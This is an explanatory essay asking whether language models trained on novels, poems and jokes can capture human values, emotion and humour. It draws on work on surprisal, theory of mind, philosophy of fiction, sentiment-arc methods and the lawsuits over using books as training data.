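# Can machine learning from literature capture human values, emotion and humour?

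## What would it mean for a machine to learn values, emotion or humour from books?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or next words in text. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of human writing, and the most popular training collections have included large numbers of novels since OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 (Roland and So, 2026, *Generative AI & Fictionality*). Novels, poems and jokes deal largely with what people care about, how they feel and what makes them laugh. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and literary critics have all asked whether a model can learn any of this from the words alone, but they do not always mean the same thing by the question.

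A scene in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* shows where the meanings differ. Mr Bennet reads his daughter Elizabeth a letter reporting a rumour that she will marry the proud and wealthy Mr Darcy. He finds this hilarious because he believes that Darcy is indifferent to her and that she dislikes him. In fact, she has come to love Darcy and fears that she has lost him. Her father expects her to enjoy the joke, so she has to laugh "when she would rather have cried."

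### Four senses of "capture"

The scene contains a joke, a feeling and at least one value, Mr Bennet's belief that neighbours exist to be laughed at. For a language model that has processed the page, capturing these could mean four things. The first is recognising them, so that the model can say that Elizabeth is hurt and hiding it, and explain why her father is amused. The second is producing them, by writing a new scene in which somebody laughs to cover an injury, or a letter as pompous as the one Mr Bennet reads out. The third is being guided by what it recognises. When a user makes a breezy remark about a broken engagement, the model recognises that the user may be hiding hurt and does not joke back. The fourth is experiencing them, which would mean that being amused or mortified feels like something to the model.

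Any of these can occur without the others, as Austen's characters show. Mr Bennet makes a joke that hurts his daughter and thoroughly enjoys it without recognising her hurt. Elizabeth laughs without feeling amused.

Psychologists find similar gaps in real people. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions*, a brain-imaging study, reports that perceiving a character's emotion and feeling it oneself engage overlapping regions, but that feeling it brings more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus. For some emotions, the perception came without the feeling. *Beyond the words*, which deals with how readers judge poems, likewise distinguishes the emotion a poem expresses from the emotion its reader feels. For values, the standard human case is psychopathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?* offers one possible explanation for mixed results, which is that people with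 psychopathy may tell right from wrong yet lack the motivation to act on it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* states this split in its title, but also notes that earlier experiments contradict each other on whether psychopathy changes people's decisions in moral dilemmas at all.

Language models are more likely than people to explain a concept correctly and then fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, though, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40 percent of those that asked them to edit one, and they misjudged a little over a quarter of the ready-made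 examples. GPT-4o, for instance, clearly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. Those models are now old and current ones rhyme far better, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. But a good explanation of a joke or a sonnet is still weak evidence that a model can write one.

### Predicting the next word

Predicting text, the task underlying this kind of learning, is older than computers that could do it well. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a game in which a player guesses a hidden passage one letter at a time and learns the right letter after each miss. In the example he printed, the player got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69 percent. Gleick (2011), in *The Information*, identifies the player as Shannon's wife Betty and the passage as part of a Raymond Chandler detective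 story. After "reading lamp on the" she missed the D of "desk" but guessed the other three letters. Misses came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. With no preceding letters to go on, the best first guess is right about 18 times in 100, while a player who knew the previous 100 letters was right 80 times in 100.

A language model plays this game with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Suppose the text so far is Austen's sentence up to "she would rather have". The numbers in this table are invented, but a real model's output has the same form.

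| Next word | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| cried | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| wept | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| left | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| danced | 1/64 | 6 bits |
| all other words together | 11/64 | |

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is in its context. A word with probability *p* has a surprisal of −log₂ *p* bits. A fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. Because the probabilities of successive words multiply, the words' surprisals add. If the model gives a full stop a probability of 1/2 after either verb, then "cried" and a full stop come to 1 + 1 = 2 bits, while "danced" and a full stop come to 6 + 1 = 7 bits. The second ending has five more bits of surprisal, so it is 1/32 as probable as the first.

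During training, the right answer is always available because it is the next word in the book. The training program looks up the surprisal the model gave that word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, usually billions of them, in the direction that would have lowered the surprisal. It repeats this for trillions of words. To write new text, a program draws a word from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

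Earlier language models estimated how likely a word was by counting how often it had followed the preceding words in a collection of text. In Roland and So's example, the model would count how often "Ishmael" had followed "Call me". These models had little basis for an estimate when a sequence had never occurred in their text, and for decades the standard version used only the two previous words. Neural networks can handle sequences absent from their training text, and today's can draw on millions of preceding words.

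Language models do this by turning words into numbers. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word or sentence, arranged so that similar meanings have similar numbers. "Cried" and "wept" have similar embeddings, so what the model learns about one carries over to the other. Many layers of arithmetic then mix each list with those of the surrounding words. The numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text are called activations. The word "laugh" starts from the same embedding in a joke book and in Elizabeth's scene, but the surrounding words give it different activations. Researchers can read activations and alter them. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations to see how the output changes.

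### Why prediction can reward attention to what characters want

Training doesn't explicitly teach a model about feelings or motives, but some researchers argue that models learn about them anyway because people's words depend on them. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, illustrated this with a detective novel in a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to reveal the murderer, and the next word is the murderer's name. To predict that word well, a model needs some grasp of the clues and the plot. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that representing a character's desperation helps a model predict the story, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm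 one.

Elizabeth's scene shows how large the advantage can be. She tells her father that she is exceedingly amused, and a few lines later the narrator says she wanted to cry. Both passages are easier to predict if a model infers that she is hurt and doesn't want him to know. A model that followed only the cheerful tone of the dialogue would predict the first passage well but the second badly.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gave the argument a more exact form. A writer's beliefs *B* and desires *D* lead to an intention *I* to communicate something, which leads to an utterance *U*. Only *U* reaches the training set, but since *B*, *D* and *I* shaped it, a model that infers them from the first half of a document can better predict the second half. Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. One type of author, type A, believed one set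 of propositions, another believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including their contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without labelling their authors, but a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network with the average activations for type A, it produced articles consistent with type A 89 percent of the time.

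So a predictor can pick up a hidden property of writers without being told it exists, and that property can then control what the predictor writes. The network contradicted itself freely from one article to the next, so Andreas did not conclude that it had beliefs of its own. A novelist's beliefs are not a list of propositions either. A language model of that time, given a narrator who had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, wrote that her mother always made it for her when she was a child.

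Training a model to predict text rewards anything that lowers surprisal, and tracking a character's mind is only one way to do that. "Laugh" and "cry" are a stock pair in English, so a model could expect "cried" in Austen's sentence with no representation of Elizabeth. It could also have memorised the sentence, since the novel is all over the internet. Success on a famous line is therefore very weak evidence that a model tracks a character's mind, and researchers have to use new stories with questions that can't be answered by word association or memorisation.

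Recognition involves both naming what a character believes and working out what follows from it, and a model can be much better at the first. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave three fairly small models a two-choice test that asked about a character's mental state and, separately, what the character would do. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A reminder of the mental state raised the second figure to 63.2 percent, which suggests that the model could often use the information but did not do so unprompted. The size of the gap depends heavily on the questions, since on another test it was never more than 8.5 points.

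### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given the opening of a story, it continues the story. It can write Lady Catherine de Bourgh's contempt for Elizabeth's family and Elizabeth's contempt for Lady Catherine, and neither attitude governs what it writes next on another subject. A base model may recognise and produce many values without being guided by any in particular. Sutskever made a related point to Huang, that pretraining teaches a model about the world and about people but does not specify how it should behave.

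Post-training is the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a particular character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe this stage as surprisingly continuous with the earlier training. Even before post-training, a developer can get a rudimentary assistant from the model by having it continue a transcript between a user and someone labelled "Assistant"; one early version put fourteen sample conversations at the top to set the tone. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more probable and harmful ones less so. On this view, the model resembles an author and the assistant is a character it has learned to write. That would explain some odd habits. For example, when asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's assistant Claude wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human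 character would.

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say they are unsure how complete this account is. On a rival view, the network has aims of its own and the assistant is a mask. Even someone who doubts the comparison with an author can use it to see why an assistant's emotional language is weak evidence that it has emotions. A novelist can write about a grieving widow without grieving. When an assistant writes that it is sorry to hear of a death, this shows that the model can express sympathy. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything like sympathy guides its later behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found internal patterns for emotion concepts that affect what Claude does. They call these "functional emotions" and say the patterns do not imply any subjective experience.

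### Two expectations

Some people see literature as a rich record of human values and feeling, and expect a model that predicts text well enough to absorb much of it. Roland and So report that the engineers who build these models commonly hold a similar belief, that the language of fiction is varied enough to cover all kinds of social life, but that this belief has gone mostly unexamined. Their experiments give it some support, since adding novels to a model's training text improved its predictions of pronouns and of words such as "know" and "want".

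Sceptics expect the opposite, that formal and statistical methods will miss what matters in a novel, a poem or a joke altogether. Results from Shannon's game slightly support this view, because players generally did worse on poetry than on ordinary literary English. But they also did worse on newspapers and scientific writing, so being hard to predict is not a sign of art. A better argument is that surprisal does not measure literary worth. As Gleick explains, a string of random letters carries more information, in Shannon's sense, than the same length of English, so gibberish would score higher on surprisal than any sonnet. A sceptic can therefore reasonably doubt that a system built to reduce surprisal will ever learn what makes the sonnet worth reading.

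## Do poems, novels and jokes resist logical and statistical analysis?

People who say that literature resists analysis may mean any of four things. The paraphrase claim is that no paraphrase preserves a poem. The truth-value claim is that literary sentences are neither true nor false, which would mean that logic cannot analyse them. The word-count claim is that counting the words in a book does not explain it. The prediction claim, the boldest, is that no statistical model can predict how readers will respond.

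These claims are largely independent of each other. Even if nobody can paraphrase a certain limerick without ruining it, a comedian who has recited it to a hundred audiences can predict which line will get the laugh, so the paraphrase claim can be true while the prediction claim is false. Conversely, an accountant can paraphrase a tax demand without knowing how the recipient will react. Logic might also handle every sentence of a novel and still miss what makes it good. The only real link is that the prediction claim supports the word-count claim. If no statistics could predict readers' responses, word counts couldn't either, and they could hardly explain how a book affects people. But word counts are a crude kind of statistics, so their failure is little evidence against better kinds.

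### What a paraphrase loses

The classic source for the paraphrase claim is *The Heresy of Paraphrase*, a chapter in the American critic Cleanth Brooks's 1947 book *The Well Wrought Urn*. Brooks objected to readers who treat a poem as a plain message with decoration added. One of his test cases, reproduced in Shmoop's *Cleanth Brooks Quotes*, is the pair of phrases "So wore the night" and "Thus night passed". Both report that a night went by, but "wore" also suggests that it went slowly and left somebody exhausted. Brooks argues that the shared report is only the "lowest common denominator" of the two phrases, so it is a mistake to take it for the meaning of either.

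Brooks thinks the loss grows over a whole poem, because a poem is built from attitudes and connotations that pull against each other. He calls its structure "a pattern of resolved stresses" and compares it to a play, which reaches its conclusion through conflict, so reporting only the conclusion leaves out the conflict.

The philosopher Ernie Lepore began a *New York Times* essay on paraphrasing poetry with an anecdote about T. S. Eliot, as the Poetry Foundation's *NYT Opinionator on the Heresy of Paraphrase* (2011) recounts. When someone asked Eliot to interpret his line "Lady, three white leopards sat under a juniper tree", he answered by reciting it again. Lepore's explanation, in a passage reposted by SikhNet, is that poems can be partly about their own wording. A synonym may keep the meaning, but it changes the wording, and only repetition keeps both. On this account, a poem can resist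 paraphrase without holding anything mysterious beyond its words.

If Lepore is right, the paraphrase claim is about substitution, and a language model does not have to substitute anything. It processes the poem's own words in order, and "wore" and "passed" lead to different activations and predictions. But Brooks's objection applies to a program that summarises each poem and then analyses the summaries, and to a person who asks an assistant for the gist of a poem and treats the answer as a substitute for the poem.

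### Can a sentence in a novel be true?

Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green* opens with Second Lieutenant Andrew Chase-White pottering in a garden outside Dublin in April 1916, delighted to have ten more days without horses. As far as anyone knows, there was no such lieutenant, so Murdoch does not seem to have been telling the truth, but she was not lying either.

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, argued that the novelist Iris Murdoch was pretending to make an assertion, without any intent to deceive. A journalist who asserts something is committed to its truth, and has to believe it and be able to give evidence for it. Murdoch takes on none of these commitments, because a shared convention suspends them in fiction. Her words still keep their ordinary meanings, since otherwise readers would have to relearn English to read novels.

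Searle works out what a novelist is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch has made no mistake if Chase-White never existed. But Arthur Conan Doyle has made one if Sherlock Holmes walks from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, because the stories are set in the real London. Novels can also contain outright assertions. Searle takes the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be Tolstoy's own opinion. The truth-value claim is therefore too sweeping even for a single novel, because its sentences may differ in what they commit the author to.

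Pretence alone does not define fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) points out that mimics and ironists also pretend to assert things, and many philosophers now look instead to what readers are meant to imagine. Searle also concluded that the author's intention, rather than any property of the text itself, makes it fiction. This matters more for statistics, because it means a computer cannot identify fiction with certainty from the text alone. A statistical classifier can still work from features that, as the Encyclopedia notes, suggest fiction without guaranteeing it, such as free indirect style, in which a third-person narrator slips into a character's own way of talking. It would do worse on a book like James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, much of which Frey invented and passed off as memoir.

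### Holmes and the snake

Searle's account covers what authors do, but readers also want to say that some things are true in a story, such as that Holmes lived in London. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed that such sentences have an unstated prefix, "in the Holmes stories", and set out when the prefixed sentence is true. He used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. In some of these worlds, somebody tells the story as known fact. Roughly, a statement is true in the story if it holds in whichever of those worlds differ least from ours. Conan Doyle never mentions Holmes's liver, but in the stories Holmes has one, because a world where he lacked one would differ from ours more than the story requires.

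Holmes's reasoning in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band" poses a problem for this rule. He concludes that a snake reached its victim along a bell-rope. The snake seems to be a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and, as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains, could not have climbed a rope. So in the worlds most like ours, Holmes was wrong. Lewis observed that Conan Doyle never quite says Holmes was right, but most readers would overlook the author's mistake about snakes and accept Holmes's conclusion.

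Lewis therefore offered a second version, which measures closeness to the beliefs that more or less everyone shared in the community where the story originated. If Conan Doyle's contemporaries took it for granted that such a snake could climb a rope, then the snake in the story climbed the rope. The second version also removes an oddity described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the first version, if Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, that is also true in the Holmes stories.

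A line of detective fiction can be true or false, but which it is may depend on what Victorian readers believed about snakes, and those beliefs aren't in the text. The logic also needs adjusting to handle contradictions. The Holmes stories put Dr Watson's single war wound in his shoulder in one place and in his leg in another, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested dividing an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and counting as true whatever is true in at least one of them. It is then true that the wound was in Watson's shoulder and true that it was in his leg, but not true that he had a wound in both. This means giving up one of the most basic rules of inference, the step from "A" and "B" to "A and B".

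Lewis wrote that he had no solution to a puzzle raised by a comic song. The singer plays Ugly Dave, an old stockman who claims to be the best at riding, whipping, branding and everything else. The joke depends on Dave's lying. Listeners get it even though a singer who pretends to be Dave pretending to tell the truth does nothing visibly different from one who pretends to be Dave really telling the truth.

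### Why a metaphor may have nothing to paraphrase

In *King Lear*, Goneril says of her father that "Old fools are babes again". Davidson (1978), in *What Metaphors Mean*, held that this sentence means exactly what it literally says, and is therefore false. If "babes" had a second, figurative meaning that covered foolish old men, the sentence would simply be true and would no longer be a metaphor. Its hidden meaning can't be that old fools are *like* babes either, because everything is like everything else in some respect, and a striking remark would become trivial.

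On this view, the metaphor makes us notice things. We may think of Lear's helplessness and his tantrums, or of the way a parent takes decisions away from a child, as Goneril means to do with him. Davidson thinks such a list has no end, and that much of what we notice is not a fact. He compares it to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. Somebody may know that it can look like a rabbit without ever having seen it that way.

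Davidson therefore agrees with Brooks that paraphrase fails, but for nearly the opposite reason. Brooks thinks restatement destroys a poem's structure of meanings, whereas Davidson thinks a metaphor has only its literal meaning, and beyond that there is "nothing there to paraphrase". He also thinks jokes do not make statements that a clever interpreter could restate in plain prose. Camp (2013) complains that Davidson never makes explicit what he means by "mean". The definition matters because anyone who counts what a speaker intends to get across as part of the meaning will find plenty to paraphrase in Goneril's remark.

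If Davidson is right, logic can handle metaphors by marking most of them false, but that leaves out what is interesting about them, their effect on readers. Psychologists can measure that effect and statisticians can try to predict it, so this argument for the paraphrase claim doesn't support the prediction claim. Davidson did insist that no manual exists for making or interpreting metaphors. That is a serious objection to a program made of handwritten rules, but a weaker one to a network that has learned from millions of examples.

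### How to draw a sentiment arc

The word-count claim is easier to test, because researchers have tried to explain novels by counting. A popular method is the sentiment arc, a curve showing how positive or negative a story's language is from beginning to end. A program scores each sentence, often by adding up ratings from a list in which "love" counts as positive and "death" as negative. It then averages the scores over a window that moves along the text, because single sentences vary too much to show a trend, and plots the averages. Here is an invented story with a window of three sentences, scored once by a word list and once by a reader who notices the irony in the last line.

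| Sentence | Word list | Average | Reader | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The morning was pleasant. | 1 | | 1 | |
| The post came late. | −1 | −0.67 | −1 | −0.67 |
| It brought news that their bank had failed. | −2 | −1.00 | −2 | −1.00 |
| He read the letter to his wife. | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.67 |
| "Marvellous," she said. "Simply marvellous." | 3 | | −3 | |

The first average is (1 − 1 − 2)/3, or −0.67. Moving the window down one sentence gives (−1 − 2 + 0)/3 = −1, and moving it down another gives (−2 + 0 + 3)/3 = 0.33. The wife's remark is sarcastic, but the word list scores it at 3, so the arc falls and then rises, as if the couple had a bad morning and recovered. Scoring the remark at −3 makes the last average −1.67, so the arc falls all the way to the end.

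Real studies use much longer windows. With 500 sentences in the window, the same mistake would move the average by 6/500, or 0.012, too little to notice. Scattered errors also tend to cancel out, but an ironic narrator causes errors that push the score the same way on page after page, so a longer window makes the curve smoother without correcting it.

In *The Emotional Arcs of Stories Are Dominated by Six Basic Shapes*, Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016) applied the method to 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright works, using a window of 10,000 words. They looked for a few simple curves that, added together in different amounts, would reproduce most of the arcs. Three curves accounted for much of the arcs' shape, and each can appear upright or upside down, which makes six shapes.

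| Shape | Movement |
|---|---|
| Rags to riches | rise |
| Tragedy | fall |
| Man in a hole | fall, rise |
| Icarus | rise, fall |
| Cinderella | rise, fall, rise |
| Oedipus | fall, rise, fall |

There is some reason to doubt that stories come in six kinds. A 10,000-word window removes everything except slow swings, and breaking smooth curves into components tends to produce a simple slope, then one bend, then two, even if the curves are share prices. Most books are also mixtures of kinds. Reagan and colleagues found much stronger large-scale patterns in the real books than in versions with the words shuffled, which is good evidence that the emotional language of stories moves in long waves, but weaker evidence for six kinds. The study also found that books with some shapes were downloaded more than others, though downloads of old books depend heavily on fame and school reading lists.

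### The dispute over smoothing

Smoothing had already caused a public argument in 2015. Matthew Jockers, a literary scholar then at the University of Nebraska, had released a program called Syuzhet and used it on tens of thousands of novels, and he too found about six basic plots. To smooth the scores, Syuzhet treated them as a sum of waves and kept only the slowest. Annie Swafford, then at the State University of New York at New Paltz, replied with a blog post, *Problems with the Syuzhet Package*. It showed that the program sometimes split sentences in the wrong places and that its word lists missed negation, so "not happy" could count as happy. Her most damaging criticism was that the smoothing could create rises and falls that were not in the scores.

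For example, a novel might score a steady +1 for its first half and a steady −1 for its second. Keeping only the waves that complete no more than two cycles over the book leaves a single wave of height 4/π, or about 1.27. It starts at 0, climbs to 1.27 a quarter of the way through, sinks to −1.27 at the three-quarter mark and climbs back to 0 on the last page. The novel never gets happier, but its arc has Cinderella's shape. Because these waves repeat, the curve also has to end at the height where it began, so it can't show a tragedy that opens cheerfully and ends low. The historian Ben Schmidt stressed this fault.

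Jockers at first defended the method, saying that he wanted only the broad shape of a plot and that the curves agreed reasonably well with human ratings. He later conceded the problem and added another kind of smoothing that doesn't force the two ends of the curve to meet. Swafford had exposed the faults partly by running the program on short passages whose ups and downs anyone could see. Jockers should have done this check before running the program on tens of thousands of novels.

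### The sentences that sentiment models miss

Better smoothing doesn't correct wrong scores, and irony is only one reason that scores miss feeling. In *Sentiment Below the Surface*, Feldkamp, Overgaard and colleagues looked for sentences whose feeling a neural sentiment model misses. They collected 6,300 lines of English and Danish literature: Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, Sylvia Plath's *Ariel*, three of Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales and 65 hymns. At least two people rated how negative or positive each line was. The model, which its developers had tuned on Twitter posts, scored the same lines, using checked English translations of the Danish ones. People found clear feeling in 3,825 lines. The model treated 1,194 of these, or 31 percent, as neutral.

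The lines the model missed tended to have more concrete words and fewer words related to excitement, control or sensations inside the body. In one, Hemingway's narrator says that the old man's "Ay" may be just the noise a man would make on feeling a nail go through his hands and into wood. People rated the sentence negative, but the model classified it as neutral. The sentence contains no word such as "pain" or "agony". Eliot thought literature should convey emotion this way, through a set of objects or a situation that he called an "objective correlative".

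The same study gives the sceptics only limited support, because the model also struggled with some non-literary writing. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, its scores correlated with people's at 0.78 for Facebook posts, 0.56 for Plath's poems and only 0.48 for travel guides. In blogs and travel guides, as in literature, the model tended to miss feeling when the wording was concrete. It was bad at understatement, which also occurs outside literature. Feldkamp and colleagues also warn that their literary sample is narrow, with a single author representing each of three genres. They deliberately left out general-purpose chat models, and a current one would have little trouble with the nail example.

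### Nan Z. Da's case against the field

Sentiment arcs are part of computational literary studies, a field that the literary scholar Nan Z. Da criticised as a whole in 2019. In *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, she re-examined several published papers and tried to reproduce some of their results. She concluded that the field's only robust findings are obvious ones.

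Da argued that most of the methods come down to comparing how often words occur, however elaborate the mathematics on top. She reported that some findings changed when she prepared the texts differently or changed the data slightly, and argued that others rested on tests that did not support the conclusion. Ted Underwood, for instance, had trained classifiers to tell detective stories from other fiction. A model trained on one period could still recognise detective stories from another, and he took this as evidence that the genre had stayed coherent for well over a century. Da objected that early and late detective stories might both differ from a random selection of novels without being much like each other.

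That is a fair worry about any classifier, but Underwood's study partly answers it. Gothic fiction was much less coherent under the same procedure, so the test could return a negative result. Several of Da's targets replied that she had misdescribed their methods. Andrew Piper accused her of drawing conclusions about an entire field from a few papers she had picked herself, which is the sort of weak generalisation she was criticising. Other critics said that much of the work was exploratory, meant to find patterns for somebody to read closely, and that standards designed for testing hypotheses did not suit it. That defence is reasonable for a study that ends in close reading, but not for one presented as evidence for a law of literary history.

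Part of the disagreement is about what counting is for. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes six uses of classifiers in this field. One is labelling more books than anybody could read, where only accuracy matters. Another is learning what marks a category, where a simple model is often better because people can see which words drive its decisions. Hoyt Long and Richard Jean So used a classifier in this second way to study haiku. They found that natural imagery and brevity were strong signs of the form, then examined the poems the classifier had mislabelled to see where the form's boundaries were unclear.

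A modest version of the word-count claim still holds. Word counts can show what haiku have in common, but not why one poem about a frog jumping into a pond has lasted for more than three centuries while thousands of others with much the same vocabulary have not.

### Surprisal and importance

Surprisal is a subtler measure than a word count because it reflects how unpredictable a word is given the words before it. Smith and Levy (2013) found in *The Effect of Word Predictability on Reading Time Is Logarithmic* that the time people spend on a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. This does not show that a book's important moments are the ones where surprisal peaks.

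The end of *King Lear* is a counterexample, because one of its lines becomes more painful as its words become easier to predict. Lear, with his daughter Cordelia dead before him, says that she will come no more, and then adds, "Never, never, never, never, never." If a model gave the first "never" a probability of 1/16, the second 1/4 and the other three 1/2 each, their surprisals would be 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits.

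Another difference is that a word's surprisal depends only on what came before it, while its importance may depend on what comes after. The bell-rope in "The Speckled Band" seems a minor oddity until Holmes works out that a snake came down it. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, counts this revaluation of earlier details among the reasons why long fiction is hard to generate. A researcher could allow for it by measuring how much each detail changes the probability of later events. That would pick out the bell-rope, but it wouldn't explain why readers care what happens. The name of a murderer and the name of his tailor can be equally hard to guess, but readers want to know the murderer's name because he has killed someone.

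### Which claims language models affect

The success of language models counts most heavily against the prediction claim. Even the small Twitter-trained model had some success in predicting how people would rate a line of Plath, so the claim was never plausible as an absolute. However, the raters were told to judge what a line expressed and not how it made them feel, which may be harder to predict. Readers also differ, and pairs of raters correlated at only 0.59 on the poems. If each rating is a shared response plus some private variation, even a perfect model of the shared part would correlate with a single reader's ratings at about √0.59, or 0.77. Predicting those ratings more accurately would require knowing something about that reader.

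Language models affect the word-count claim less directly. They are statistical, but they use the order and context that word counts discard, so the failures of word counts are no longer a good guide to what statistics can do. Bamman and colleagues found that prompted models from 2024 could match specially trained classifiers on established tasks, but not on newly devised ones. Language models are not much better than word counts at explaining literature, though, because a correct classification that depends on billions of parameters doesn't show what makes a poem a haiku.

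Language models do not refute the paraphrase and truth-value claims. Even the best gloss of "So wore the night" that a model could write would still be only a paraphrase of the line. Better software won't settle whether Holmes was right about the snake, because that depends on what "true in the story" means. Language models do undermine an argument that people have built on these two claims, that a machine must be able to restate a poem or assign truth values to its sentences before it can do anything intelligent with it. A model can continue Goneril's speech in character without doing either.

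## What does fiction teach a model that other text does not?

The obvious test of what novels contribute to a language model is to train one model with them and another without them, but few researchers have done this. Novels were standard training text for years before anyone looked closely at their effect.

### How novels entered the training data

The habit of training language models on fiction began with BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Computer scientists introduced it in 2015 in a project on matching books to films. Roland and So report that other researchers liked it partly because it kept whole books with their sentences in order. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it in 2018, and Google soon combined it with Wikipedia to train BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. Roland and So call the presence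 of fiction in training data since then "a striking historical accident".

Later collections were larger and murkier. According to Elkins, OpenAI drew 8 percent of GPT-3's training text from each of two book collections, Books1 and Books2, and did not disclose their contents. Meta trained its early Llama models partly on Books3, a set of about 170,000 books from a private file-sharing site. Roughly a third of them are fiction, ranging from work by Nobel laureates to Dungeons & Dragons novels. Meta then turned to Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library that holds more than 7.5 million books, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

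### Why Meta wanted books

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, mostly of fiction, sued Meta for training Llama on their books. The *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. The negotiations went badly, and in spring 2023, after the question was raised with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to use the LibGen copies it had already downloaded. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". The judge ruled for Meta on the training claim because the plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments, but added that such training will be illegal in many circumstances.

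In the other leading case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge held that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies was not. The court later gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, according to the L.A. Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Authors began to receive the first payments, about 70 percent of each award, in November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026).

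The records in *Kadrey* clearly show that developers valued books, but for reasons that apply to nonfiction as much as fiction. One of Meta's expert witnesses called books "long but consistent", which makes them useful for training a model to keep track of a long text. The court added that they are generally well written and grammatical. Elkins points out that the litigation record does not establish whether fiction itself produced a measurable gain.

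Meta did test fiction separately, according to the technology news site dev.ua. Adding fiction to Llama's training data improved its results by 6 percent on BoolQ, a set of 15,942 yes/no questions. Adding fiction together with science and technology books improved them by 4.5 percent. This is the most direct evidence from inside a large developer, but it doesn't overturn Elkins's point. Extra text of any kind might have helped, so the test shows the effect of fiction only if the comparison model had the same amount of other text. BoolQ is also an odd test of the benefits of novels, because its questions are mostly about facts in short encyclopedia passages.

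### Two models, one trained partly on novels

Roland and So controlled for the amount of text by training two copies of BERT from scratch on 2 billion words each. The Wikipedia model trained only on Wikipedia articles, while the mixed model trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels from Smashwords, a self-publishing site. They then took passages that neither model had trained on, hid the words one at a time, and counted how often each model's top guess was right.

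| Test passages | Wikipedia model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

The Wikipedia model correctly guessed more than half the words in novels without having trained on any, since much of the English in novels also appears in encyclopedia articles. The mixed model's twelve-point advantage on novels is large, but any model tends to do better on the kind of text it trained on, whether or not it is fiction.

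A better sign that the novels taught something general is that the mixed model predicted a couple of dozen words better on Wikipedia itself, although it had trained on a quarter less of it. These are most of them:

| Kind of word | Words that fiction improved |
|---|---|
| Pronouns | you, your, he, him, she, her, herself, them |
| Thought and desire | know, want |
| Possibility | could, would, wouldn('t) |
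| Speech and questions | say, asks, what, how |
| Indefinite words | something, anything, nothing |
| Others | eyes, get, quite, really, eldest, scorer, £, € |

The mixed model did worse on proper names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words where its performance fell most. This interested Roland and So because the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher had treated the proper name as the central device of fiction. The name "Elizabeth Bennet" appears to refer to a particular woman, but no such person exists. A pronoun like "she" instead refers to someone the passage has already introduced. Roland and So conclude that training on novels made the model better at keeping track of people through a text.

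That is plausible, but some of the words, such as "scorer" and the pound sign, have little to do with imaginary people. Roland and So also emphasize that "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appeared only inside quotation marks in the test passages, and infer that fictional characters reason through dialogue. But the passages came from Wikipedia, whose style guide discourages contractions except in quotations. The finding may show only that the mixed model learned to handle speech from novels, since an encyclopedia contains little of it.

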